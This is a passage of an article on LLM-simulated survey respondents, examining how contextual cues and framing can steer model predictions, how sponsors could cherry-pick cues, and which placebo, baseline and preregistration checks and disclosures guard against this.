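Unfavourable background raised support for the GDPR by 15 points, mostly because it got undecided people to give an opinion. Without background, 46% said they didn't know. With unfavourable background, only 29% did, and most of the others chose "support". Among people who gave an opinion, support barely changed, from 83% to 85%.

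This matters for predictions because researchers often leave "don't know" out of the prompt. A model that has to choose a side resembles a respondent who has already made up their mind, so the simulation may not properly reproduce the effect of background information that moves people from "don't know" to an opinion. The experiment also shows that the slant of a text does not reliably predict its effect on people.

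A bare question may leave out something important, as the objection says, but a cue restores context only if respondents had that context. For the GSS spending questions, the interviewer reminded respondents that no problem is easy or cheap to solve, then went through a list of areas one at a time. Adding that introduction and the earlier items to the prompt would bring it closer to the interview, but asking the model to consider environmental policies would not, because the interviewer didn't ask respondents to do so.

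Respondents also answered in the context of their own lives. All of them lived in the United States in 2022, so a cue that gives the country and year is accurate for everyone. Some probably thought about environmental policies when they answered, but many may have thought of a recent heatwave or their own bills. A cue about policy adds that topic to the context for every simulated respondent, though only some of the real respondents had it in mind.

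Even an accurate description of the subject can bring back the wrong context. "Considering the anti-poverty policies of the United States in 2014" would be a reasonable cue for the welfare question, but it mentions poverty, which the GSS wording avoids, and might push the prediction from the second row of the table above toward the first. Policy cues, unlike cues that give only the place and date, therefore often introduce considerations the respondents didn't have.

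### Two descriptions of the same German drivers

Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026), in *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, framed the same simulated people in two ways. They wrote profiles of 514 respondents to a German survey from summer 2025. Each profile covered 57 attributes, such as political views, driving habits and concern about the climate. GPT-4o mini then answered as each person in 16 simulated quarters, each time rating from 1 to 6 how much that person supported approving no new combustion-engine cars from 2035. The prompt also contained the person's previous answers and the latest simulated results for Germany and their home state.

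Each profile began with a short summary. The climate-forward version highlighted the person's concern about climate change and trust in the government's climate policy, while the neutral version described their politics more broadly. The full profile followed in both cases, so the two prompts differed mainly in emphasis.

The researchers compared the summaries in German and English, with and without a series of invented news events. In three of the four comparisons, more of the simulated people ended at the highest level of support with the climate-forward summary than with the neutral one. In the fourth, in German without news events, more did so with the neutral summary. With the neutral English summary and news events, level 5 became more common than level 6.

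Some individual answers changed considerably. One person had chosen the highest level of support in the real survey. In English, the simulated version of that person stayed at 6 throughout with the climate-forward summary, but with the neutral summary it dropped to 4 in the third quarter and stayed there. In German, it kept its high support with either summary.

These results show that emphasis can change a simulated population, but they don't isolate the effect well. Support rose with both summaries, and the average levels hardly differed in the versions without news events. The researchers used a setting that minimises random variation, but did not measure how much the results would vary between runs. They also put each quarter's results into the next quarter's prompt, so a small early difference could grow.

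The framing was also part of the respondent profile, so it differs from a contextual cue. No later survey exists to show whether either simulation correctly predicted how German opinion would develop. Someone could choose the climate-forward English version to get a high figure for support, or the neutral version to get a more moderate one, and nothing in the simulation itself would show which forecast was better.

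### Whether models react to wording as people do

If models reacted to framing as people do, researchers could use them to find out how a frame would change a survey's results. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen et al., 2023) tested this with nine models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Of its 2,578 pairs of questions, 739 tested five known effects of wording and format on people's answers, and the rest only added typing errors or scrambled letters. For example, people are more likely to agree with a statement than to choose it from two alternatives, and they react differently to "forbid" than to "not allow". In written surveys, they favour options near the top of a list.

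None of the nine models matched people on all five effects. All of them changed their answers when the questions contained typing errors, which hardly affect people. Models with chat training reacted less than their counterparts without it to the changes that influence people, but more to the typing errors. How well a model matched real opinion distributions did not indicate whether it would react to new wording as people do. A model that predicts answers to one version of a question well may therefore be wrong about another.

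Newer models still react strongly to political wording. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on ten political subjects in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One experiment swapped terms preferred by opposing sides of a debate, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and left the rest of the question unchanged. This moved the models' positions by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

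Sometimes the new term reversed which side a model supported. This happened in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The closed models differed widely on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

Another experiment was closer to domain framing. One version of a question about immigration might first mention pressure on public services, while the other might mention immigrants' contribution to economic growth. The average difference between such versions was 1.14 points. However, the multiple-choice versions were separate statements rather than the same question with different introductions, so agreement with the statements themselves could explain part of the difference.

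In these experiments, the models gave their own positions rather than predicting survey answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so their results show that models are sensitive to political wording, but not whether they are more sensitive than the public. The welfare experiment showed that people can be very sensitive to wording too.

Two other studies compare models' responses with results from experiments on people. Hoq and Weninger (2026) repeated a survey experiment about how accurate people judge claims to be in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of the effects varied between models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested how emotions affect judgements about public assistance for people in financial trouble. Sadness made many models more generous, as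 it does people. Anger often made models more generous too, although it makes people less generous.

Most of these experiments used emotional or politically loaded text, so they provide little evidence about neutral-sounding phrases like Zhao and colleagues' cue. But models often react differently from people, so a researcher can't assume that a cue affects a model's prediction the same way it would affect a person's answer in an interview.

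### How one detail changes the unstated ones

Gui and Toubia offer a more general explanation of why a small change to a prompt can have unwanted effects. In an experiment with people, the researcher changes one thing and everything else about the participants stays the same. With a simulated participant, the model infers whatever the prompt leaves out, so changing one detail can change all of those inferences.

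Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this effect in simulated shopping. They asked GPT-4o mini about 40 supermarket products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the usual price. A higher price in the prompt also raised the model's estimates of what the shopper had paid last time and what competing products cost. As a result, simulated purchases rose with the price before falling. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans on the same products, purchases fell as the price rose.

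The same argument applies to a cue before a survey question:

$$P(a \mid q, c) = \sum_{u} P(a \mid q, c, u)\, P(u \mid q, c)$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $q$ the question, $c$ the cue, and $u$ everything the prompt doesn't specify about the respondent. The formula applies the inference over hidden contexts described earlier to the person answering. The cue can change how a given person would answer, which is the first factor in the sum, and the probability the model assigns to each kind of person, which is the second.

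Suppose the model predicts that 85% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans will say the country spends too little on the environment. If it weights the parties equally, its overall prediction is 65%. A cue about environmental policies then makes the respondent seem more likely to be a Democrat, which shifts the weights to 70/30. The prediction rises to 73%, even though the estimates for each party haven't changed. If the survey interviewed equal numbers of both, the extra eight points come entirely from simulating too many Democrats.

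In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found such changes in survey simulations. They gave several models a respondent's age and sex and asked how high a priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. They put one of two statements before the question. One mentioned national security, pressure on public resources and the rule of law, and the other immigrants' contribution to the economy.

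The researchers then asked the simulated respondents about their party, ideology, race and citizenship, and about five other political issues. The distribution of these answers depended on which statement came first. Reading a sentence about border security can't change a real person's race, so the models must have been simulating different groups of people. The smallest model, with four billion parameters, showed an especially large shift, which suggests that Llama 3.1-8B might have a similar problem.

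The size of the shifts is hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues combined fixed traits such as race with opinions on other issues, and a statement might influence those opinions in real people too. Random variation also raises their measure above zero. With 30 answers per statement, as in most of their tests, an evenly split yes-or-no question would show an average difference of about 0.10 even if the statement had no effect.

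A fuller respondent profile leaves the model less to infer, and it does help, but not reliably. In Lin and colleagues' survey test, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the simulated groups less alike for several models. The groups became more alike after the researchers added religion and answers to questions closely related to immigration.

Adding detail may also lead a model to give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When Gui and Toubia specified the price of a competing drink, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it was no more expensive and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are much less consistent, partly because many don't check the other price. In another test, as the researchers expanded the shoppers' profiles from 14 traits to 30, the predictions became more accurate at first and then got worse.

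A policy cue could cause both problems. It may lead the model to assume that the respondent follows politics, and to give the policy more weight in its answer than someone who had hardly heard of it would.

In the shopping experiments, Gui and Toubia wanted to know the effect of price alone, so any other change was a mistake. A survey researcher, by contrast, usually wants the model to draw conclusions from the setting. If the cue is "in 2022", the model should also adjust its assumptions about prices, the news and the government, because all of these were different in 2022. These inferences are a problem only when they don't fit the people in the survey.

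Gui and Toubia's remedy was to describe the experiment in the prompt. Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. The equivalent for a survey might be to tell the model that respondents never saw the cue, but Gui and Toubia studied only purchases.

### Judging a change without survey data

Researchers usually need survey data to judge a change to a prompt, but there are exceptions when the wording follows from facts about the survey. If a prompt has the wrong year, correcting it is sensible whatever happens to the prediction. Naming the country has improved predictions for so many questions and places that a researcher can reasonably expect it to help with a new question.

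There is much less evidence about cues that identify a policy or subject area. Their effect on accuracy depends on the errors the model already makes, which can differ even between models of similar quality. Huang and Lee asked models to predict whether people agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale. On average, GPT-5.4-mini's predictions were 0.67 points too far toward agreement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 0.56 points too far toward disagreement. A cue that moved both models moderately toward agreement would make Claude's average more accurate and GPT's less accurate. Without the survey results, a researcher could see that both averages had moved but not which had become more accurate.

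It is worth testing a cue on older questions, but success on one task may not carry over to another. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, compared 252 set-ups for simulating 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires. The set-ups differed in the model, its settings, the amount of demographic detail and how the questions were grouped. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 in the real data but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. Set-ups that did well on one measure of accuracy often did poorly on another.

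The sample of 85 people was small, so some of the apparent error could be chance. Cummins checked this by repeatedly splitting the real respondents in half and using one half to predict the correlation in the other. The typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations. On average, only 45% of the simulated set-ups did better than the real people, but at least one did in 99.7% of the splits. Someone who chose the set-up after seeing the results could therefore almost always present a simulation that seemed better than a human sample.

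Cummins also reanalysed the third study in *Out of One, Many*, which compared the relationships between different answers in simulated and real data. Across 66 defensible set-ups, the match ranged from a weak correlation of 0.23 to a strong one of 0.84. Contextual cues would add another choice to those Cummins examined.

### Choosing the cue that suits the sponsor

Companies including Ipsos, Qualtrics and Toluna already sell simulated respondents, so a sponsor with an interest in the result can easily commission a forecast. Suppose the German parliament is about to vote on ending the sale of new petrol and diesel cars. An environmental group pays for a simulation of 2,000 people, and the analyst tries five cues as well as the plain question. These figures are invented:

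| Cue | Predicted support |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Considering transport policy in Germany | 51% |
| Considering air quality in German cities | 56% |
| Considering Germany's climate targets | 59% |
| Considering jobs in the German car industry | 44% |
| Considering the cost of living in Germany | 40% |

All five cues are accurate, relevant and free of obvious bias. The group publishes the 59% figure, but a carmakers' association with the same table could publish 40%. Each could truthfully say that it used a representative set of profiles and a neutral question, and added context to make the simulation more realistic.

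Either could also report a margin of error of about two percentage points, the usual figure for a random sample of 2,000. That margin covers only the chance variation between simulated people. Simulating 20,000 people would shrink it to less than one point at little extra cost, but the 19-point gap between the two cues would remain.

The sponsor gains from choosing even if cues have no bias on average. If their effects on the prediction follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the largest of $k$ independent effects is on average

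$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(e_1, \dots, e_k)\right] = c_k\,\sigma$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_k$ are the effects of the individual cues, and $c_k$ depends only on the number of cues. $c_k$ is about 0.85 for three cues, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. If the effects have a standard deviation of five points, picking the most favourable of five cues adds about six points to the result, and picking the most favourable of ten adds about eight.

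This can happen even when the analyst is honest. Someone who expects strong public support for the ban may find 59% more plausible than 40% and conclude that the climate cue works best. Reporting the 59% figure then feels like ordinary quality control, even though the analyst chose it because it matched their expectations.

Real polls can be slanted too, as the welfare question shows. Smith warned in 1987 that a politician who looked only at the answers on "welfare" might think it safe to cut assistance programmes, while somebody who looked only at the answers on "the poor" could make the opposite mistake. But respondents hear the wording of a real poll, and anybody who reads the published questionnaire can object to that wording. In a simulation, the published question can be neutral while the cue appears only in the prompt.

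The people most directly harmed are those whose concerns the cue leaves out. In the example, the climate cue could hide opposition among people who depend on a cheap car to get to work, and the cost-of-living cue could hide support among people who live beside busy roads. Legislators may then pass or reject a law because they misjudge what voters want. If the forecast is reported in the news, it may also influence the opinions it was supposed to predict. The real people whom the simulated respondents stand for may never find out about the forecast, so they may have no chance to object that it misrepresents them.

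Publishing the exact prompt would show readers that the 59% came after a mention of climate targets, but it would not tell them about the other cues. If the group also had to report every cue it tried, with the results, readers would see that predicted support ranged from 40% to 59% depending on the subject the prompt mentioned. The carmakers' figure would no longer look like a contradictory finding, because it would appear in the same table. Legislators would still not know which prediction was closest to public opinion, but they could see that the simulation was inconclusive and that they needed a real survey.

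## Checks that tell eliciting from steering

A contextual cue may make predictions more accurate by drawing out latent knowledge, by pushing the model toward a popular answer, or just by adding words. Researchers can narrow down the cause by adding control conditions. Most of these need only more prompts, which are easy to run, but some also need survey results.

| Check | Explanation it can rule out | Cost |
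|---|---|---|
| Placebo cue | Any extra words would have had the same effect | One more version of each prompt |
| Wrong-domain or wrong-year cue | Any mention of policy or of a date would have had the same effect | One more version of each prompt |
| Two cues that lean in opposite directions | The slant of the cue determines the answer | Two more versions, which take some care to write |
| Cue without a respondent profile | The cue works by helping the model use the profile | Two more versions, with and without the cue |
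| Comparison with the majority answer | The model does no better than one fixed answer | Survey results |
| Scoring both accuracy and distributional error | A gain on one measure hides a loss on the other | Individual survey answers |
| Predictions fixed before a survey's release | The model memorised the results, or the researcher chose the cue afterwards | Months or years of waiting |

### Placebo cues and wrong cues

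A placebo cue should match the real cue in length, position and grammar. The placebo for "Considering the environmental policies of the United States in 2022" might be "Considering the questions on this page of the printed survey form".

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used this kind of control with language models as judges, giving them no explanation, a real explanation or a placebo explanation with no real content. GPT-4o was right 36.7% of the time without an explanation, 40.0% with the placebo and 43.3% with a real one, so the placebo produced about half the gain. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with either kind of explanation than with none. None of the differences were statistically significant.

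*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found that placebos, which add irrelevant information to a prompt, sometimes changed models' ratings more than demographic descriptions did. The changes from placebos followed no clear pattern, while those from demographic descriptions were more systematic. Researchers should therefore try several placebos and compare the direction of the changes as well as their size.

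Huang and Lee found a similar effect when they gave family income as a bracket instead of a dollar amount, a change that tells the model almost nothing new about the respondent. On the vaccine safety question, the change moved GPT-5.4-mini's predicted distribution 0.118 further from the survey (in Wasserstein distance) and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.132 closer. Someone who tested only Claude could mistake the new format for an improvement.

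A wrong-domain cue should change only the subject, and a wrong-year cue only the year. *Signal or Spurious Cue?* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the closest published test, used wrong countries. It had five models forecast individual survey answers from six countries, with prompts that sometimes named the country where the survey took place and sometimes one chosen at random.

The random labels moved the forecasts toward opinion in the named country by 0.214 on the study's scale. Telling the models that the label was random barely changed this shift, so telling a model that respondents never saw a cue may not correct for the cue's influence either. The true country improved accuracy, reducing the average Brier score by 0.040, while the random labels had no clear effect on accuracy. Models thus follow a cue whether or not it is right, and only comparing the forecasts with real answers shows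 that the correct cue was useful.

Swapping labels has limits too. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) included a swapped-country condition in a test on European survey data, but states that its design can't separate accurate knowledge of a country from a stereotype. Its prompts that didn't name a country also contained information about it. A simple classifier identified the country 28.7% of the time from the categories in the respondent profiles alone, compared with a baseline of 3.3%. Before testing a cue, a researcher should check how much of the cue's information the prompt contains without it.

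### Cues that lean in opposite directions

A researcher could put "Considering the damage from pollution in the United States in 2022" before the environmental question in one prompt and "Considering the cost of environmental rules in the United States in 2022" in another. The people surveyed are the same, so a model using information about them should make roughly the same prediction for both prompts.

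Suppose the plain prediction is that 50% will say "too little", the pollution cue raises it to 62%, and the cost cue lowers it to 46%. The 16-point gap between the two cued predictions comes from the slant of the wording. Their average is 54%, four points above the plain prediction, and latent knowledge could explain at most those four points.

Lin and colleagues used another check that needs no survey data. They asked questions about race, which no statement about immigration could change in a real person. Epidemiologists call such outcomes negative control outcomes. The researchers put each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that the answers could not influence one another.

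The check mostly takes computing time. For most models, the researchers simulated 100 people and ran each one 30 times with each statement. The check can miss a problem if the control question is poorly chosen. In a related test about book recommendations, some models' answers about demographics hardly differed between conditions, even though the main result kept changing as the researchers added detail to the profiles.

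### Removing or swapping the respondent profile

If a cue changes the predicted shares equally with and without a respondent profile, it probably isn't helping the model interpret the profile. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) has suitable conditions for this check, with prompts that share one structure and name either no country, a country alone, or a country with a description of the respondent.

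Replacing a respondent's profile with somebody else's is more informative than removing it. The prompt keeps its length and form, but the profile no longer matches the respondent. Unless the prompt contains other facts about the respondents, the model can't tell them apart, so any accuracy the profile still adds must come from a change in how often the model predicts each answer overall.

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, swapped profiles in this way in two surveys of Americans but did not test cues. When the prompt contained no other facts about the respondent, adding the person's own profile brought the predicted population shares 8 to 10 percentage points closer to the survey. A randomly chosen person's profile did the same, so this improvement depended little on whose profile was used. The right profiles mattered for differences between groups, where the models reproduced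 40% of the real differences in one survey and 34% in the other, compared with only about 1% with the wrong profiles.

In their main test, the prompts also contained eight of the respondent's real answers to other questions. The researchers grouped the predictions made with swapped profiles in two ways, by the income in the prompt and by the respondent's real income. In the survey, people earning $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely to own stocks or similar investments than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. The predicted gap was 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt but 2 points when grouped by real income, so the models had relied on the income label and made almost no use of the respondent's own answers.

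The same regrouping could show how a cue affects the predictions. If the cue widens differences between groups only when the predictions are grouped by the label, it is making the model rely more on its assumptions about the group.

### Baselines and scores

The majority answer is the easiest baseline, and the earlier Social Security calculation showed how much it can change the interpretation of a result. *When Synthetic Users Fail* added a lookup table by demographic group, a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It built all four baselines from half of the respondents and tested them on the other half. On World Values Survey questions, the lookup table predicted 38.8% of answers correctly, while the four language models predicted 17.0% to 24.9% correctly when they gave single answers. A cue would have to add about 14 percentage points for even the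 best of these models to match the lookup table.

Scoring both individuals and distributions also requires care with the measures. Agreement with individual respondents rose in 23 of Huang and Lee's 24 comparisons between prompts, but in eight of those 23 the average squared error rose too. Because the agreement score corrects for chance, spreading out the predictions can raise the score even if they come no closer to people's answers.

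### Fixing predictions before the results exist

A researcher can rule out memorised results by choosing the cue and recording the model's predictions before the survey's answers are released. This also prevents the researcher from picking whichever cue turned out best. It is slow, because a survey like the GSS publishes new answers only every year or two. It is quicker to use a survey published after the model's training data ended, with web access switched off, but the researcher could then choose the cue after seeing the answers.

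Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, had seven models predict the results of yearly surveys of staff in security operations centres, who watch an organisation's computers for attacks. The surveys ran from 2017 to 2025, some before the end of the models' training data and some after. If the models had memorised results, their predictions should have been more accurate for the earlier years. The researchers found no such difference, but the predictions matched the surveys poorly in every year, so there was little accuracy that memorisation could have explained.

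Their framework also requires that every model get the same prompt structure and a description of the role it should play, but no sample answers. The researchers run each prompt ten times. When models predicted a whole group's answers, the predicted distributions were nearly identical from run to run but often far from the real ones, so consistent answers are not evidence that the framing is harmless.

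The framework uses the same framing in every prompt, naming the subject and telling the model to represent a population of experts with diverse viewpoints. It doesn't measure how much this framing contributed, because doing so would require varying the wording.

### Shuffling the changes over time

Predictions for several years need a separate check, such as the shuffling test that Daryani and colleagues used to tell knowledge of timing from a general trend. Its score is the average match between the directions of the predicted and real moves on the cultural map, minus the average match after shuffling:

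$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(m_i, s_i) - \bar{C}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's move in period $i$, $s_i$ is the real move and $n$ is the number of periods. The cosine is 1 if both moves point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. $\bar{C}$ is the average match after shuffling.

Suppose a country becomes more secular in one period and puts more emphasis on self-expression in the next. A model that predicts both moves correctly has an average match of 1, which drops to 0 if its two predictions are swapped. A model that predicts the same diagonal move in both periods scores 0.71 either way. Its predictions capture the general trend but not when each change happened.

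In the study, $T$ was 0.123 for Gemini, 0.085 for Claude, 0.049 for GPT and 0.003 for Qwen, and only the first two differed significantly from zero. The test has little power with short series, and most countries had only three surveys, which gives two periods and one possible swap. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, GPT also showed some knowledge of timing. When the researchers instead left out nine countries with incomplete data, only Gemini did.

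The GSS spending questions have much longer series, so they would suit this test well. Their results are percentages rather than positions on a map, so a researcher could correlate predicted changes with real ones instead of using the cosine.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The table shows what Zhao and colleagues' four spending questions might look like with proper controls. All the figures are invented. They give the percentage of people who say the country spends too little, first in the survey and then in a model's predictions. The true-domain cue names the policies the question is about, and the wrong-domain cue names transport policies before every question.

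| Question | Survey | No cue | Placebo | True domain (eliciting) | Wrong domain (eliciting) | True domain (steering) | Wrong domain (steering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security | 65 | 52 | 53 | 61 | 51 | 63 | 62 |
| Environment | 60 | 50 | 50 | 58 | 49 | 61 | 60 |
| Big cities | 45 | 53 | 52 | 48 | 54 | 63 | 62 |
| Welfare | 25 | 42 | 42 | 32 | 43 | 52 | 51 |
| **Average error** | | **12.0** | **11.5** | **4.0** | **13.0** | **12.0** | **11.5** |

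In the eliciting pattern, the true-domain cue raises the predictions that were too low and lowers those that were too high, while the wrong-domain cue barely changes them. In the steering pattern, both cues raise every prediction by about ten points, which makes the predictions for the first two questions look excellent and those for the other two much worse. Researchers who tested only Social Security and the environment would see a large improvement and miss the problem.

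A simple regression can separate the two patterns when there are more questions:

$$s_i = \alpha + \beta e_i$$

Here $s_i$ is how far the cue moved the prediction for question $i$, and $e_i$ is how far the prediction would have had to move to match the survey. The constant $\alpha$ is a shift of the same size and direction on every question, and $\beta$ is the share of the original error that the cue corrects. For the true-domain cue, $\alpha$ is 0.8 points and $\beta$ is 0.66 in the eliciting pattern, while $\alpha$ is 10.5 points and $\beta$ is 0.04 in the steering pattern.

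Random variation in the plain prediction affects both $s_i$ and $e_i$, which can make $\beta$ positive even if the cue does nothing. To avoid this, the researcher should run the plain prompt twice and use one run for $s_i$ and the other for $e_i$.

Real results will probably fall between the two patterns. If the wrong-domain cue produces half the improvement, only the other half can come from naming the right subject. Even a clear eliciting pattern could come from a rough impression, such as that Americans like Social Security and dislike welfare. That impression is still information about the public, but it may not be specific to 2022.

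### Checks that need little or no survey data

Some errors are visible in the predictions themselves. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, AAAI 2026) presents a quality-control assessment for use before anyone pays for a large survey. Nine models rated how harmful various claims were to specific groups on a six-point scale, answering as men, as women and as an average person.

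Part of the assessment tests logical consistency. If men give a claim an average rating of 2 and women give it 4, the average for both can't be 5. In the weak version of the test, the average only has to lie between the two groups. The strong version also requires the same mix of men and women for every claim on a topic:

$$\mu_{\text{average}} = q\,\mu_{\text{men}} + (1-q)\,\mu_{\text{women}}$$

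Here each $\mu$ is a mean rating and $q$ is the share of men, which must be the same for every claim. Of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt reported in the paper, only 12 passed the weak test when the average had to lie between those of the groups for at least 80% of claims, and only 19 passed the strong test.

The other part tests whether the predictions match what stakeholders, such as the people who would use them, already expect. For example, men and women should agree that "a circle is round" is a harmless claim, but they should differ on claims about abortion. GPT-4 predicted no difference on the harmless claims, but a difference of only 0.07 points on abortion. One version of GPT-3.5 predicted a difference of 3.42 points on abortion, but also 0.45 points on the harmless claims. None of the nine models passed the full assessment.

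Training a version of GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims made it meet the expectations on every topic, but its score on the weak consistency test fell from 44% to 19%. A model can therefore match people's answers more closely while its predictions become less coherent.

The consistency test may be too strict when a model gives men and women nearly the same ratings, because a small random error can then push the overall average outside the range between them. It would still be an easy way to check a cue. If a cue led a model to predict that 80% of Democrats, 60% of independents and 45% of Republicans wanted more spending, but that 85% of all people did, the predictions would clearly be inconsistent. But if the predictions were consistent without the cue, a cue that raised all four figures by ten points would pass the test.

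### Questions that no survey has asked

The main weakness of all these checks is that a new question has no known majority answer, no distribution to score against and no past change to shuffle. Placebos, wrong cues and opposing cues still show how strongly the wording affects the prediction, but not which prediction is closest to public opinion.

Wang and colleagues recommend first testing a simulation on questions that people have already answered, with a separate test for each kind of estimate the study will report. A simulation that passes may still fail on new questions. The researchers suspect that a respondent's earlier answers will be less informative for new questions, so models may depend even more on demographic labels.

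Asking some people is more reliable. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, usually small enough to tell whether support for a policy is closer to 40% or 59%. Wang and colleagues also point to methods that use a small set of human answers to correct a model's predictions.

### What a study should disclose

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for behavioural research that uses language models. Researchers state what they used each model for, complete separate entries for models with different purposes, and mark items that don't apply instead of leaving them out. *When Synthetic Users Fail* adds recommendations for simulated respondents, including separate scores for individuals and populations, baselines without a language model, and the rate of unusable answers. That rate was 85% when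 Llama 3.1-8B had to give percentages for World Values Survey questions.

For a study of contextual cues, a reader would also need to know:

- the wording of the plain prompt, the controls and every cue the researchers tried, with the results for each;
- whether they chose the cue before or after seeing the survey answers;
- when the model's training data ended, when the survey results came out and whether the model could search the web;
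- the exact model, its settings, the number of runs and the dates on which they ran it.

The dates matter because companies can change a model without changing its name. When Huang and Lee repeated part of their experiment one to two months later, the effect of the formal prompt on GPT-5.4-mini's agreement score had grown from 0.057 to 0.125. They could not tell whether the model had changed or the difference was random.

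Researchers should publish the prompts as templates, without the real respondents' details. In one of the surveys Wang and colleagues used, the four demographic facts and eight earlier answers in a prompt were enough to single out 90% of respondents. If researchers forecast answers to a question that no survey has included, they should also list the older questions on which they tested the cue, including those where it made the prediction worse.
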